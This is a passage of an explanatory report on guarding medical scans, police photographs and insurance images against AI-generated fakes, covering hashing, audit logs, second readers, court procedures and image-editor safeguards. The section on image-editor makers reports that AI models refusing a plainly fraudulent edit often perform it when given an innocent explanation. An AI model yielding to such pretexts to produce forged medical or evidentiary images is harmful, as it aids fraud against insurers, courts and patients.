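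Yaben and colleagues recommend first taking these systems off the public internet, because none of them appeared to need direct access. Remote staff can connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted link into the hospital's network. They then recommend encryption and proper logins, followed by encryption of the stored files and regular software updates. The first step is inexpensive, but when the researchers scanned the systems again after notifying those responsible, fewer than 5% of the changes they tracked were meaningful reductions in risk, and even those may have been coincidental. Most of the software makers they contacted were sceptical or blamed their customers, although none of the six products the team installed required a login for DICOM connections.

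Police can protect a picture in transit by computing its hash early. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024) advises hashing a file before and after copying it, and again before storage. In one of its examples, a photographer brings a camera from a crime scene to a laboratory, copies the memory card to two read-only CDs and starts the custody record. Staff hash the files, lock the CDs away and wipe the card. Wiping the card is acceptable because the profession defines an "original" as any accurate and complete replica of the first recording, according to OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Management* (2024). Before trial, staff hash the files on one CD again and check that the values match.

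A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the files since the laboratory hashed them, but the court must rely on the photographer for what happened between the scene and the laboratory. Hashing the memory card at the scene would shorten the period that the hash doesn't cover, and would take a few minutes and some equipment.

An insurer that receives a picture by email should ask for the original file instead of a screenshot or a copy forwarded through a messaging app. TechRadar's *In an era of deepfakes, can digital evidence still be trusted?* explains that investigators rarely treat a screenshot as definitive, because they need to trace it to the underlying data. The original may still contain metadata, compression traces and content credentials. The file may also reveal where the claimant lives, so the insurer should explain why it wants the file and delete what it does not need.

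### Storing it

An archive needs to verify its users' identities and limit what each can do. Most hospital staff need to view scans and very few need to replace them, so the two permissions should be separate. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful. Encrypting stored files helps keep thieves from reading them, but SWGDE points out that encryption does not demonstrate integrity. Anyone who holds the key can decrypt a scan, change it and encrypt it again.

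An audit log records who opened, changed or sent each file. It can expose an insider who tampers with images, as long as the archive's administrators cannot edit the log and somebody reviews it. An alert would be useful when a scan's pixels change after a radiologist has reported on it. The log won't reveal changes made before the scan reached the archive.

A hospital can also keep a second copy of its images elsewhere and compare the two automatically. Hashing only the decompressed pixel values avoids the constant false alarms that whole-file hashes would raise when staff correct misspelt names and other data in DICOM files. If the second copy updates automatically from the first, it will soon contain the same alteration. The main cost is storage. This is one of the few measures that would catch the removal of a nodule from a patient's first scan.

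In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed in January 2025 to make multi-factor login mandatory and expand the encryption requirements. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 4,000 comments, some about cost and the burden on small and rural providers. The department now expects to act in July 2027 at the earliest and has not explained the delay. The existing rule, which requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, remains in force.

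The objection about cost has merit, since many small practices say they lack the money, staff and expertise to meet tighter rules, according to Physicians Practice's *Small practices face growing cybersecurity burden as federal rules tighten* (2026). This objection applies most strongly to ongoing work, such as reviewing logs, and hardly at all to disconnecting an archive from the public internet. A small clinic can pay a company to host its archive, but it then depends on that company's honesty and competence. SWGDE advises anyone using outside storage to sign a contract that sets out the vendor's duties, and to have a way to document access and prove integrity without relying on the vendor.

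The British government's *Digital Imaging and Multimedia Procedure v3.0* recognises that police forces increasingly keep master and working copies on secure servers instead of write-once discs, and that this raises questions about tampering. Nobody can overwrite a write-once disc, but a server needs permissions, hashes and logs to give the same assurance.

In SWGDE's other worked example, somebody emails a video to an agency, and the server records the date, time, file name and hash. A technician downloads a working copy, checks its hash against the original's, and makes thirteen enhanced stills. The technician uploads these with their hashes and signs the log. If the defence disputes a still, its expert can repeat the steps from the same video. The procedure reflects professional consensus, but SWGDE offers no trial of how often it prevents or exposes tampering. Hash comparison is reliable,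 provided the first hash came from a genuine file.

SWGDE recommends against watermarking evidence because a watermark changes the file's contents and can obscure the picture. Tordjman proposes putting invisible watermarks in medical scans, so a hospital whose scans may end up in court would have to choose between the two recommendations.

### Relying on it

Radiologists already compare new scans with old ones when old ones exist, so this check takes only minutes. It works best for detecting the removal of a tumour that appears on an earlier scan. Wang and colleagues did not test it, because their side-by-side pairs came from different patients.

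Repeat imaging protects a patient whose scan has been altered to show a tumour, because a new scan on a different machine before surgery or radiotherapy would show healthy tissue. A low-dose chest CT gives about as much radiation as six months of natural background, a small dose to accept before removing part of a lung. Doctors often order further scans or a biopsy at this stage anyway, so they have a fair chance of discovering an added tumour before treatment. Repeat imaging does little for a patient whose tumour was erased from the scan, because nobody has a reason to order another test.

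Asking a second radiologist to look for signs of editing brings mixed results. On X-rays that the models had made from a real one, Wang's four readers agreed only slightly about which were fake (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Two readers would thus often catch different fakes. If their judgements were fully independent, at least one would catch

$$1 - (1-0.34)^2 \approx 56\%$$

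of these fakes, up from 34%. But at least one would also flag 14.6% of genuine X-rays, up from 7.6%. A second reader makes sense for a scan that already looks doubtful and is a poor way to screen every patient.

Training people to spot synthetic images is inexpensive, but the evidence that it works is weak. Tordjman's team published a teaching dataset of genuine and generated X-rays with interactive quizzes alongside its 2026 *Radiology* study. The RSNA announcement reports no test of whether the quizzes improve detection. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, a 2022 study of synthetic heart scans, nine cardiologists did no better than guessing at first, but their average score rose by about 20% on a second test. Zhou's readers had more mixed results after training.

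Quizzes can also go out of date. Overly smooth bones were a sign of pictures that GPT-4o made in 2025, but a doctor who learns to look for them may trust a newer fake that lacks them. Teaching readers when to be suspicious may stay useful for longer. The vitiligo study, *When expertise fails*, treats spotting a synthetic image as a separate task from diagnosing the disease it shows, which would explain why the senior dermatologists did not use what they knew until the researchers prompted them.

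For insurers, the most important safeguard is to have a person investigate before the company refuses a claim because a detector flagged it. The software used by the insurer described earlier flags 90 altered images and 495 genuine ones out of 10,000. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 195 hours. If the handler asks all 585 claimants for the original file, four in five of the honest ones still have it, and none of the forgers can produce one, 396 honest people are cleared. The remaining claimants are 99 honest people and 90 forgers, so refusing them all would be unjust. The insurer needs further evidence, such as an inspection of the car, a repairer's report or an undamaged version of the same photograph online.

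The reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the software. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose staff simply confirm a detector's score could face the same argument. The wording of the insurer's first letter matters too, because an accusation of fraud can damage an honest customer's ability to buy insurance elsewhere, while a request for a better copy takes them a few minutes.

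### Showing it to a court

Police and prosecutors should disclose the original image, any processed version and the processing notes. SWGDE's processing guidelines say that all of these may be discoverable, meaning that the other side may be entitled to see them. Whoever processed the image, or somebody who understands the technique, should be ready to testify. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* adds that accredited laboratories require examiners to pass regular proficiency tests, which give a court some evidence of competence.

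The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute published two bench cards, which are short guides for judges to use during a hearing. One covers evidence that a party admits was made or altered with AI, such as an enhanced photograph, and the other covers suspected fakes. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*, the cards list questions about source, chain of custody, metadata and verification, and a judge may need to appoint a neutral expert in difficult cases.

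Runyon (2025), in *Deepfakes on trial*, reports three simpler questions from Maura Grossman for judges to ask about an item of evidence: does it seem too convenient, has the original file or device gone missing, and is the reason given for that convoluted or hard to believe? Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* describes a British family case in which a recording of a spouse making threats appeared just when the other party wanted immediate custody. The court found that AI had generated it. The questions suit that case but can mislead in others, because honest people lose phones and an abuser may have destroyed the device. A "yes" gives a judge a reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not prove that the item is fake.

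Expense and delay are serious objections here too. Heaton and colleagues warn that forensically investigating every disputed item could severely slow the courts and disadvantage people who cannot afford experts. Judges can reduce the expense and delay by ordering the cheaper steps first, such as producing the original file or having the witness appear in person. The Cyberjustice Laboratory also suggests that judges explain the evidence rules to people without lawyers and warn them, away from the jury, about sanctions for false material. The warning may stop someone from submitting a picture that an app "improved" in ways they do not understand.

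### What the makers of image editors do

Companies that run image editors can refuse requests, mark the results and keep records. In 2025 OpenAI described a system with several layers of refusal. The chat model may decline, classifiers may block the request before the image model runs, and a further check may block the finished picture. Such systems work best on content that is harmful whatever its purpose, such as sexual images of children. They work less well when the harm depends on how the picture is used. A picture of a dented car door could be for an insurance claim or a film, and one of a fractured wrist could be for a lawsuit or a medical lecture. When people used ChatGPT to make fake receipts that year, OpenAI said such pictures had legitimate uses, including financial education.

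Experiments suggest that refusals by AI models rarely stop people from faking medical images. Wang and colleagues used two commercial models and two methods on 320 cases and obtained all 1,280 X-rays, so no case was ultimately refused. Chen and colleagues altered 60,000 medical images with ten editors, and a South Korean journalist obtained a forged medical record from a chatbot within minutes. None of this work was designed to measure refusals, and the researchers may have repeated some requests. Safety testers often find that a system that rejects a plainly fraudulent request will make the same edit when given an innocent explanation. Stricter refusals would also block teachers and researchers, and would not affect models that people run on their own computers.

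Records may therefore be more useful to an investigator than refusals. An account history showing that a claimant uploaded a photograph of an undamaged car and asked for a dent would be far stronger evidence than a detector's score. But an insurer usually needs the customer's consent or a court order to get that history. Companies also delete records to protect their users. OpenAI's developer service, for example, has by default kept its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so an insurer that first doubts a photograph two months later may be too late. Keeping every user's pictures for years would help investigators, but it would also create a large store of private photographs, including medical ones, that someone could steal.
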